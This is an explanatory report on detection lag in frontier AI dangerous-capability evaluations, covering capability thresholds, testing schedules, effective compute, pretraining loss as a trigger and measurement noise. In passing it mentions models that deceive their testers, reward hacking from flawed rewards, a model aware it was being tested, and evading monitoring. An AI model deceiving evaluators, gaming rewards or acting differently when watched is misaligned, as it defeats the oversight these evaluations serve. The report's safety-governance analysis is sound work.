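# Detection lag in dangerous-capability evaluations

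## Capability thresholds, periodic tests and the lag between them

Detection lag is the time between when an AI model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, and when its developer concludes that it has. The lag matters because the largest AI developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach these thresholds. They mostly find out whether a model has reached one by testing it at intervals. The tests take anywhere from days to months, and some give the wrong answer. Meanwhile, the model may stay in use under the old safeguards, and a stronger one may already be in training.

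### Frameworks and thresholds

In a frontier safety framework, a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, the level of each that calls for stronger safeguards, and usually the safeguards themselves. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed. The frameworks began as voluntary promises and have since influenced legislation. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) now has a second framework intended to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

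Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for instance, set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold needed better protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, but *Responsible Scaling Policy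 Version 3.4* (2026) keeps nearly the same wording for chemical and biological weapons.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the quantities developers could use to set thresholds. Training computation is easy to measure, but a limit on it catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of some number of deaths, would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. Capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to harm than computation, but it is still only an indirect proxy for the danger.

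How much it matters when a model crosses a threshold depends on the threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, whereas a model that acts on its own, deceives its testers or attracts capable thieves can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. For a Critical threshold, detection lag therefore matters from the moment a model crosses it in training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked early evidence of a Critical cyber capability to more urgent work on safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

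### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a set of tasks or a study that measures whether a model has a given capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists four forms. In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions. In the second, it answers open questions and a person marks the answers. In the third, it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out activities that an attacker would need to perform. In the fourth, called an uplift trial, volunteers attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and researchers compare their results with those of a control group without the model to measure how much difference it made.

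For the gravest threats, evaluators test stand-ins for the dangerous act, such as answering questions on how to synthesise a pathogen, and infer the threat from the scores. They cannot test the act itself because it would be unethical to give an amateur a model and see whether they build a bioweapon.

Stronger evidence takes longer to gather. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a new model with an older one the developer already considers safe can be done within days, mostly with automated benchmarks. Checking whether the model supplies a specific skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold, and longer if the first results look worrying. Simulating most of an attack, with novices working with and without the model, measures risk most directly, but it takes so many resources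 that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) gives a running example of a numerical threshold, a 10% success rate at writing code that spreads through a computer network and does damage. Experts then have to agree on whether a model's measured capability exceeds it. Most companies define their thresholds in words, though METR identifies xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on benchmark figures.

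### Training stages and checkpoints

A model's capabilities change at each stage of its development. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, and engineers then add tools and software that let it act. Throughout this process, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. A test result therefore describes one checkpoint, with whatever prompting and tools the testers gave it.

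In principle, a developer could test every checkpoint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages from the Google DeepMind framework that allow for capability tests on several candidate versions of the same model when a pretraining or post-training run finishes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that if developers test earlier, a half-trained model may do badly on a benchmark simply because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, and that researchers cannot reliably extrapolate from an early snapshot to the finished model.

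OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and gives this as a reason for building automated tests that can keep pace. But dangerous-capability evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, so every developer has some gap between rounds of testing.

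### Effective compute

Effective compute measures how far a model has advanced during such a gap. Unlike raw training computation, it also counts gains from better algorithms, which let a developer get more out of the same chips. In Anthropic's definition, effective compute has grown by a factor of K when the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have if its developer had trained it with K times the computation.

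Suppose a company trained its baseline model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It trains the successor with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and an improved algorithm that needs half as much computation to reach any given performance. The successor then performs as the baseline would have with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so its effective compute is four times the baseline's, although the company only doubled the number of operations.

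The developer calculates the factor from performance, so it depends on which tasks the developer chooses. The same successor model might be 4x ahead at coding and 2x ahead at biology. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question. It had no way to convert improvements in prompting and tools into the same unit, so it counted those in calendar months.

### The standard example

The standard example uses three illustrative numbers. A model's true score on a test rises by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute, the capability threshold is a true score of 50%, and effective compute grows 10x a year across successive models. The true score is the average the model would reach on an unlimited supply of tasks like those in the test if testers drew out everything it can do. An actual test has a limited number of tasks, so it only estimates the true score.

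Nobody measured these values for a particular company, but the growth rate is plausible. In Anthropic's example of a normal year of progress, computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain.

Effective compute that grows 10x a year doubles about 3.3 times a year, or once every 3.6 months. At 10 points per doubling, the true score rises about 33 points a year, or 2.8 points a month, and would go from 0% to 100% in about three years. Scores on real tests tend to flatten near the bottom and the top, so a straight line is a fair approximation only around the middle, where the threshold sits.

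The trend also hides jumps between models. A company might have a model with a true score of 45% and follow it with one that has four times the effective compute and scores 65%. No finished model scored 50%, because the crossing happened during the successor's training. Scores can also rise faster within a training run than the yearly trend implies. With a constant supply of chips, the second half of a pretraining run doubles the total compute used, which adds 10 points if a half-trained checkpoint scores roughly like a smaller finished model. In a three-month run, that increase takes six weeks, a period in which the trend across models would have added about 4 points.

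### Lag and overshoot

Detection lag is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the crossing being detected. Overshoot is how far past the threshold the model is at detection, measured in points of capability or multiples of effective compute. The literature sometimes uses one word for both. For example, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes lags in noticing a crossing but measures them "in units of AI progress", which makes them overshoots.

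The same lag in months produces a larger overshoot when progress is faster. In the standard example, effective compute grows 3.2x during a six-month lag, and the true score reaches about 67%. If progress runs twice as fast, so that one year brings what two years used to bring, effective compute grows 100x a year. The same six-month lag then produces a tenfold overshoot and a true score of about 83%. This matters in practice because Anthropic names a doubling of this kind, from 9x to something like 81x a year, as one of the signs that AI has begun to automate AI research.

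Both the lag and the overshoot affect the risk of harm. The lag is how long people could have misused or stolen an under-protected model. The overshoot indicates how capable the model had become by the end of that time, and so whether safeguards designed for the threshold still suit it. If a company happened to stop training just as the model crossed the threshold, but only detected the crossing much later, the lag would be long and the overshoot would be zero.

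### Five delays

The time between a crossing and working safeguards divides into five parts.

After a model crosses a threshold, the developer first waits for the next scheduled test. That test may fail to detect the crossing, for example because of bad luck with a small set of tasks or because the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. A miss usually adds another full interval to the lag. The test that does detect the crossing also takes time to run. Automated benchmarks can be quick, but human studies are slow. Anthropic (2026) reported that studies such as a laboratory trial on biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

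Many developers have one group run the tests and another rule on the results, which protects the testers from commercial pressure but adds a handover. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a written report went to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. Anthropic wanted testing and the decision together to take, ideally, about a month, starting when a model became notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested.

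The last delay is the time it takes to act. If the full safeguards were not ready, the same policy allowed quicker substitutes, such as blocking certain answers, switching users to a weaker model in the dangerous domain, or moving the weights to an isolated network. A developer can nearly eliminate this delay by building the safeguards ahead of time.

If capability grows at a steady rate *g*, then

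overshoot = *g* × (waiting + misses + running + deciding + acting).

Strictly, detection lag ends with the decision, so only the first four delays count toward the overshoot at detection. Adding the time to act gives the overshoot when the new safeguards start to work. If the developer pauses training as soon as it has decided, *g* drops to zero for this last delay, and the model gets no more capable while the engineers work, though the new safeguards are not yet working.

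In the standard example, tests start every six months, a model crosses the threshold halfway between two of them, and the next test fails to detect the crossing.

| Delay | Months | Points added | Effective compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | 3 | 8.3 | 1.78 |
| One missed detection | 6 | 16.6 | 3.16 |
| Running the test | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.10 |
| Deciding | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.10 |
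| **At detection** | **10** | **27.7** | **6.8** |
| Acting | 1 | 2.8 | 1.21 |
| **When safeguards start** | **11** | **30.5** | **8.3** |

The total overshoot is the sum of the points added at each stage, or the product of the multiples of effective compute. Without the miss, detection would have come after four months, at 11 points past the threshold instead of nearly 28. Cutting a week of meetings shortens the lag as much as cutting a week of waiting, but in this case meetings took only two weeks, while waiting and the miss took nine months.

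A company can measure from its own records how long it spent running evaluations, deciding and acting. It cannot measure the time spent waiting for a test or the delay from tests that missed the capability, because both depend on when the model crossed the threshold, which the company does not know. Public accounts of fast reactions therefore cover only part of the lag. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations of the company's Astra model over "the past few days", a conclusion reached the night before, and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. The response was quick, but the announcement gives no date for when Astra or an earlier checkpoint first had the capability.

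### Forecasting errors and misplaced thresholds

A late response can come from a wrong forecast rather than from detection lag. Suppose a developer forecasts that its models will pass the threshold in November, and they pass it in August. The forecast is wrong by three months, but if a test happens to fall in August and gives a signal, the detection lag is only the time it takes to run the test and decide. A developer can also forecast the month correctly, schedule no test for it and find out half a year later. The two errors are connected in practice because developers use forecasts to plan their testing (Anthropic required an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next round of testing), but the first calls for better forecasts and the second for better tests.

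A misplaced threshold is harder to notice. In the standard example, suppose the real danger begins at a true score of 40%, but the company has set its threshold at 50%. Even a perfect test, run every day, would then trigger 10 points late, which is one doubling of effective compute or 3.6 months, although the detection lag would be zero. More frequent testing can't reduce this error. That requires a better understanding of who might attack, what they lack, and how much of it the model supplies. The error can easily arise because a test score is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

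A threshold can also be set below the level at which the danger begins. If the danger begins at 60% and a company with a 50% threshold detects the crossing three months late, at 58%, the company has broken its own rule, but the delay has done no harm.

### Thresholds that someone has to judge

The discussion so far assumes that a model crosses a threshold at a definite moment. This is true of a threshold such as 50% on a defined test, even if nobody observes the crossing, but many real thresholds are less precise. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Reasonable experts could disagree about how many systems that requires and which ones count as hardened. A model that improves steadily will therefore go from clearly below the threshold to clearly above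 it through a period when experts could disagree about whether it has crossed.

After more than two years of using capability thresholds, Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

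In cases like these, detection lag has no single value, but one can still put limits on it. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical level, and then could not rule that level out for Astra. If the earlier verdicts were right, any crossing came between those models and Astra, so the lag cannot be longer than the time since the last correct negative verdict. The lag may also be negative. A developer needs less evidence to say it cannot rule a level out than to say the model has reached it, so a cautious developer can make its decision before the model crosses the threshold. The early decision then counts as prudence or as a false alarm, depending on how soon the crossing follows.

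The automated-research threshold in Anthropic's current policy is harder still, because one of the two ways to meet it depends on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice both its expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three earlier generations of models, and to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. A change in speed takes time to show. If growth in effective compute jumped from 9x to 81x a year, then after three months effective compute would have grown 3x, where the old trend predicted 1.7x. That gap is less than one doubling, and a single unusually good model could also produce it. Capability keeps growing at the doubled rate while Anthropic waits for clearer evidence, so each month of lag behind this threshold adds twice as much overshoot as it would have before.

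## How the interval between tests limits detection

However good a test is, a developer learns nothing from it between rounds. If the test gave the model's true score immediately and the developer made a decision about the result the same day, the only delay left would be the wait for the next test. This case isolates the part of the detection lag caused by the interval between tests.

### Testing at fixed multiples of effective compute

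Suppose the developer tests whenever effective compute has grown by a factor *k* since the last test. The model crosses the threshold at an unknown point between two tests, so assume that the crossing is equally likely at any point in that interval on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same length. This scale fits the standard example, where each doubling adds 10 points. It also fits steady growth, because if effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, every doubling takes the same time.

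Let *u* be the share of the gap that remains when the model crosses, from 0 (just before the next test) to 1 (just after the last one). Effective compute grows by *k* to the power *u* before the next test, so

overshoot = *k*ᵘ.

The overshoot cannot exceed *k*. The average value of *u* is one half, so the geometric mean of the overshoot, which averages the logarithms, is √*k*. This is also the median. The ordinary average is a little higher, at (*k* − 1)/ln *k*, because the largest overshoots raise it. For example, with a test at every 4x, the geometric mean is 2x and the ordinary average is about 2.2x.

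Company frameworks have used multiples of 2x, 4x and 6x, which give typical overshoots of about 1.4x, 2x and 2.4x. In the standard example, these overshoots are 5, 10 and 13 points past the threshold, and the worst cases are 10, 20 and 26 points past it.

Halving the overshoot in points requires twice as many rounds of testing. With effective compute growing 10x a year, testing at every 4x increase takes about 1.7 rounds a year, and testing at every 2x increase takes about 3.3. Reducing the typical overshoot to one point would take nearly 17 rounds a year.

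This assumes that the developer can tell when effective compute has grown by *k*. A developer can easily make the mistake of counting only computation and leaving out better algorithms. At Anthropic's normal pace of 3x a year for each, a developer that applied a 4x rule to computation alone would wait 15 months for its next test. Algorithms would also have improved 4x by then, so effective compute would have grown 16x.

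Besides better algorithms, raw computation leaves out other factors that affect what a model can do. Epoch AI, in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, points to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and to the tools and systems a model can use after release. Neither necessarily shows up in the size of the model's main training run.

### Calendar intervals

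If effective compute grows 10x a year, it takes 12 × log₁₀ *k* months to grow by a factor of *k*. Solving this for *k* gives the overshoot that a calendar interval allows.

| Rule | Longest wait (months) | Largest overshoot | Typical overshoot | Most points past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2x | 3.6 | 2x | 1.4x | 10 |
| Every 4x | 7.2 | 4x | 2x | 20 |
| Every 6x | 9.3 | 6x | 2.4x | 26 |
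| Every 3 months | 3 | 1.8x | 1.3x | 8 |
| Every 6 months | 6 | 3.2x | 1.8x | 17 |

At this speed, a six-month rule is slightly stricter than a 4x rule. When progress speeds up, the 4x rule becomes stricter. At 100x a year, it requires a test every 3.6 months, while the six-month rule allows 10x between tests. The advantage of the six-month rule is that nobody can argue about whether six months have passed. A developer can use both rules and test at whichever point comes first.

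If a company tests only finished models, and each has four times the effective compute of the last, its tests are 4x apart no matter what its calendar rule requires. Finishing models more often narrows this gap. At the same yearly rate of progress, a company that finishes a new model every month increases effective compute by only 1.2x from one model to the next.

### Inside a single training run

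Effective compute grows by a roughly constant factor each year, but within one training run the chips perform about the same number of operations each day. The run's total compute therefore grows linearly, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

A 100-day run has used a quarter of its computation by day 25, so the last fourfold increase takes up the final 75 days. A 4x rule requires only one test in that time.

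Suppose the finished model will have ten times the effective compute of its predecessor, which the developer has already tested. If checkpoints again score like smaller finished models, the new model matches its predecessor on day 10 and reaches 4x its predecessor's effective compute on day 40. The next test would come at 16x, on day 160, but the run ends on day 100. A model that crosses the threshold on day 41 then trains for another 59 days before anyone tests the finished version. By then it has 2.4x the effective compute it had at the crossing and is 13 points past the threshold.

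If tests were run every ten days instead, the gain between tests would shrink over the run. Compute doubles between days 10 and 20, which adds 10 points, but grows by only 11% between days 90 and 100, which adds 1.5 points. Evenly spaced tests are therefore much more frequent than necessary late in the run if the only concern is overshoot, but they make more sense if the concern is lag. A model that could do harm before release poses a risk throughout 59 days of training under the old safeguards, even if it gains little in the final days.

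Post-training can change a model's abilities a great deal without much extra computation, so a developer that schedules tests by multiples of compute also needs to test after each major stage of post-training.

### Testing more often near the threshold

So far every interval has been fixed in advance, which wastes tests on models far below the threshold and leaves too few for models close to it. Factories have the same problem when they monitor a production line with an X̄ ("x-bar") chart, a standard type of control chart. Inspectors usually take a small sample of products at regular intervals, plot its average on the chart, and raise an alarm when the average falls outside set limits.

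*X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (Reynolds, Amin and colleagues, 1988) uses each sample to decide when to take the next one. If the sample average is inside the control limits but close to one of them, inspectors sample again soon. If it is close to the target, they wait longer. The limits stay the same, so only the timing changes. The paper compares the average time to an alarm under fixed and variable schedules and finds the variable one "substantially more efficient".

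In the standard example, suppose a developer tests every six months while the last score was below 33%, and every month once it is higher. Six months of normal growth take a model from 33% almost exactly to the threshold, so a model that scores below 33% should not cross it before the next test. A model that starts at 20% scores 37% after six months, and the developer switches to monthly tests. The model crosses the threshold late in the eleventh month, and the test at the end of that month detects it. Monthly tests from the start would have detected the crossing on the same day, but with eleven rounds of testing instead of six.

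The saving depends on the speed of progress staying within bounds. If growth doubles to 100x a year when a model scores 32%, the model will score 65% by the next test, six months later. Control charts have a similar weakness. Amin and Miller (1993), in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals*, summarise earlier theory as favouring variable intervals "for all but very large process shifts". A very large shift moves readings straight from normal to far outside the limits, so no reading near the limit triggers a shorter interval first. A new model that scores 70% when its predecessor scored 30% is a shift of this kind.

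Variable schedules are also awkward to run. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* treats frequent interval changes as a practical complication and proposes rules that switch far less often. Sudden changes would be even harder for a laboratory that runs trials with human volunteers, since it has to recruit people and book equipment weeks ahead.

In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed running automatic tests more often as a training run approaches the level of the best existing model. The intervals between tests would shrink exponentially after 10²² operations, training would stop automatically if the tests showed a sudden jump in capability, and no run would exceed 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset would first train with far less computation than the best existing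 model used, then pause to check how much better the result was.

The proposed daily tests at the end of a run prevent almost no overshoot if capability grows smoothly, because on day 99 of a 100-day run, one more day adds only about 0.15 points in the standard example. The tests are worthwhile if abilities can appear abruptly late in training, which was Hillebrandt's worry.

Frequent tests also take time. Hillebrandt gives no figures, but if each round takes three days and training stops for it, ten rounds add a month to the run. If training continues, the results describe an earlier version of the model. For example, a two-week study that starts on day 50 ends on day 64, when the model has been trained with 1.28 times as much compute as the version tested.

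The proposal's fixed numbers are out of date. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. Algorithms had improved so much that models far more capable than those of 2023 would stay under Hillebrandt's upper limit.

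### Two-stage testing

A developer can use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. The developer runs a cheap test at every checkpoint and begins a full evaluation, with expert red-teamers, agentic tasks or human trials, when the result reaches a set level or has moved by a set amount since the last full evaluation. The quick comparison with an older, safe model that the Frontier Model Forum describes can serve as the cheap test.

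With this arrangement, detection lag depends much less on the interval between full evaluations and mainly on how well the proxy measurement tracks the dangerous capability. Suppose a developer checks the proxy daily and can use it to predict the true score in the standard example to within 5 points. If the developer starts the full evaluation when the prediction reaches 45%, the true score is between 40% and 50%, so the evaluation starts at most 3.6 months too early and never late. On a six-month schedule, it could start 17 points late.

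The developer can allow for a known error of 5 points in either direction. It is more dangerous if the first-stage signal misses a source of progress, because the prediction can then stay at 40% while the true score rises past 70%, and the developer never starts the second stage.

### Pretraining loss as the cheap signal

The most obvious candidate is one that developers already calculate. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

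loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are the same number. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, since a file takes less space when a program can guess most of what comes next.

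In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using loss to compare models across developers and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

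Pachocki's essay goes beyond a signal for testing and proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some objections to such a limit matter less for a first-stage signal, because the signal only starts an evaluation, while the limit halts development.

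Loss is useful in the first stage because it takes little compute to measure and is available at every checkpoint. It covers a very wide range of abilities in a single number and reaches a ceiling more slowly than benchmarks do. The developer also has it before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that works through rewards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return.

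OpenAI's figures also show how quickly a fixed testing schedule can go out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Between tests six months apart, loss would now fall by about 0.078, compared with 0.011 at the earlier rate.

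OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, a successor would reach Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 in 2.5 to 4 months. At the old rate, it would have taken 1.5 to 2.5 years.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of unseen text for the test.

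### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is the most serious for detection. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it reflects none of the gains from that training. To show how large these gains can be, Kaplan compares loss with an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability. Indices of this type put models evaluated on different tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) statistically "stitches" many benchmarks together without assuming any relation between a model's training compute and its performance.

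| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A developer that ran its full evaluations when a model's loss reached 0.89 would have tested GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss, while the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

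Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A test trigger based on pretraining loss would not have fired during most of that period.

Even when loss does change, the capability gain per unit of loss varies. In the Anthropic figures that 机器之心 reproduces, the capability index rose 4.7 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index rose 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011. Rounding accounts for only part of this roughly fivefold difference in loss. According to the same report, METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's capability index to match the acceleration in OpenAI's loss.

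Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open-weight models to estimate how much progress does not show up in pretraining loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the capability index rose over time 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

If that share held in the standard example, loss would capture only 48% of the growth. A developer that relied on loss to test at every 4x would actually test at about every 18x, or once every 15 months. The multiple would be 8x at one end of Ivanov's interval and 256x at the other. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to the leading closed models, and the calculation assumes that index points and test points move together. Still, the error is large enough that loss can't be the only signal.

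A capability index measured after post-training would fill much of this gap, though it arrives later and costs more. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measurements: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a new model takes part in capability research, which would give evaluators time to finish.

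### Comparing losses and gaming them

Loss per token depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, but one company uses 1.3 tokens where the other uses one. The total loss is the same, but if the loss per token is 0.80 for the company that uses fewer tokens, it is 0.62 for the other. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters removes this difference, provided both companies use the same text. A developer can ignore the problem when it compares its own models on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

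Kaplan's second objection is that developers can game the loss. A developer can make it look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or by training partly on a different objective. This does the developer almost no commercial harm, because customers do not pay for a low loss. Lowering a capability index is harder, since the company must either sell a worse product or lie. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice tricks that crude, but expect disputes over what counts as gaming.

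If a loss of 0.70 triggers a halt, a company has a strong reason to report 0.71. The incentive is weaker if that loss triggers only a round of tests, though the company still has reason to avoid tests that take weeks and delay a release. Misreporting is much less of a concern when a company uses the loss internally as a first-stage signal and wants to know the answer.

Kaplan's third objection applies only to the limit. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue scores in unintended ways. Among four recent Claude models that went through post-training together, those with stronger pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model also showed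 the most awareness that it was being tested.

On balance, Larsen and colleagues favour a limit, but they warn that while it holds, researchers will keep finding better algorithms that they can't yet use for larger gains in pretraining. If the limit is later lifted or broken, months or years of improvement could go into one model. Its score would then rise much further between two tests than any schedule based on past growth would allow for.

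### Sudden gains in capability

Every calculation above assumes that the true score rises smoothly. Researchers have disagreed about whether dangerous abilities improve this way since at least 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* described tasks on which scores were near zero for small models and jumped for larger ones. Hillebrandt's 2023 essay drew on this work and on the reply that some of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. If only an exactly correct answer counts, a model gets no credit for steady improvement on the steps that lead to it.

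Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model's accuracy on each step rises by 5 percentage points with every doubling of effective compute. If success on one step does not affect the others, the model's chance of getting all ten right is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | |
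| 80% | 11% | 5 points |
| 85% | 20% | 9 points |
| 90% | 35% | 15 points |
| 95% | 60% | 25 points |

The values in the first column rise evenly, while those in the second seem to start rising sharply. A developer that tested at every 4x increase could see 20% at one test and 60% at the next, twice the rise in the standard example, even though the underlying skill had not changed abruptly.

This explains the jump, but the danger from an attacker who needs all ten steps to work does rise quickly, as the second column shows. Evaluators can get better warning of that rise by awarding partial credit, because the score for single steps climbs from 75% to 85% while the chance of complete success is still at or below 20%.

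Later work has made prediction look harder than this example suggests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, but multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong answer, which can shift as models grow. A smooth loss curve therefore need not produce a smooth or predictable accuracy curve, even on simple tests.

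The mathematics results of 2026 raise the same difficulty at the frontier. Success at proving an open conjecture is close to all-or-nothing, and Pachocki could say only afterwards that such results began at a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. None of this proves that the underlying skill jumped, but a developer that had no partial measure of the skill beforehand has the same problem either way.

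Capability growth can also change speed without a jump. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A developer can handle a change of speed more easily than a jump, because shorter intervals between tests can compensate for it once someone notices.

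Shorter intervals between tests help little when a capability rises abruptly. If a new training method takes a model from 49% to 69% in one step, monthly tests will still find it 19 to 22 points past the threshold. A 20-point gain between two finished models may instead have built up over weeks of training, in which case testing checkpoints during the run helps. If the gain was abrupt, the developer has to have safeguards ready before applying the new method, or try the method first on a model small enough to remain below the threshold afterward.

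## Measurement noise and the number of test tasks

Because a test has a limited number of tasks, a model can score above or below its true score by chance. A model with a true score of 50% might solve 20 of 50 tasks in one test and 30 of 50 in another. A developer that ignores this noise can miss a threshold crossing or raise a false alarm.

### The standard error of a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of similar tasks. If the tasks are independent and the model either passes or fails each one, the typical size of the chance error is

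standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. At a true score of 50%, this comes to 7.1 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.5 points with 400. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so with 50 tasks the model will usually score between 36% and 64%. In the standard example, it takes ten months of progress to cover that range. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

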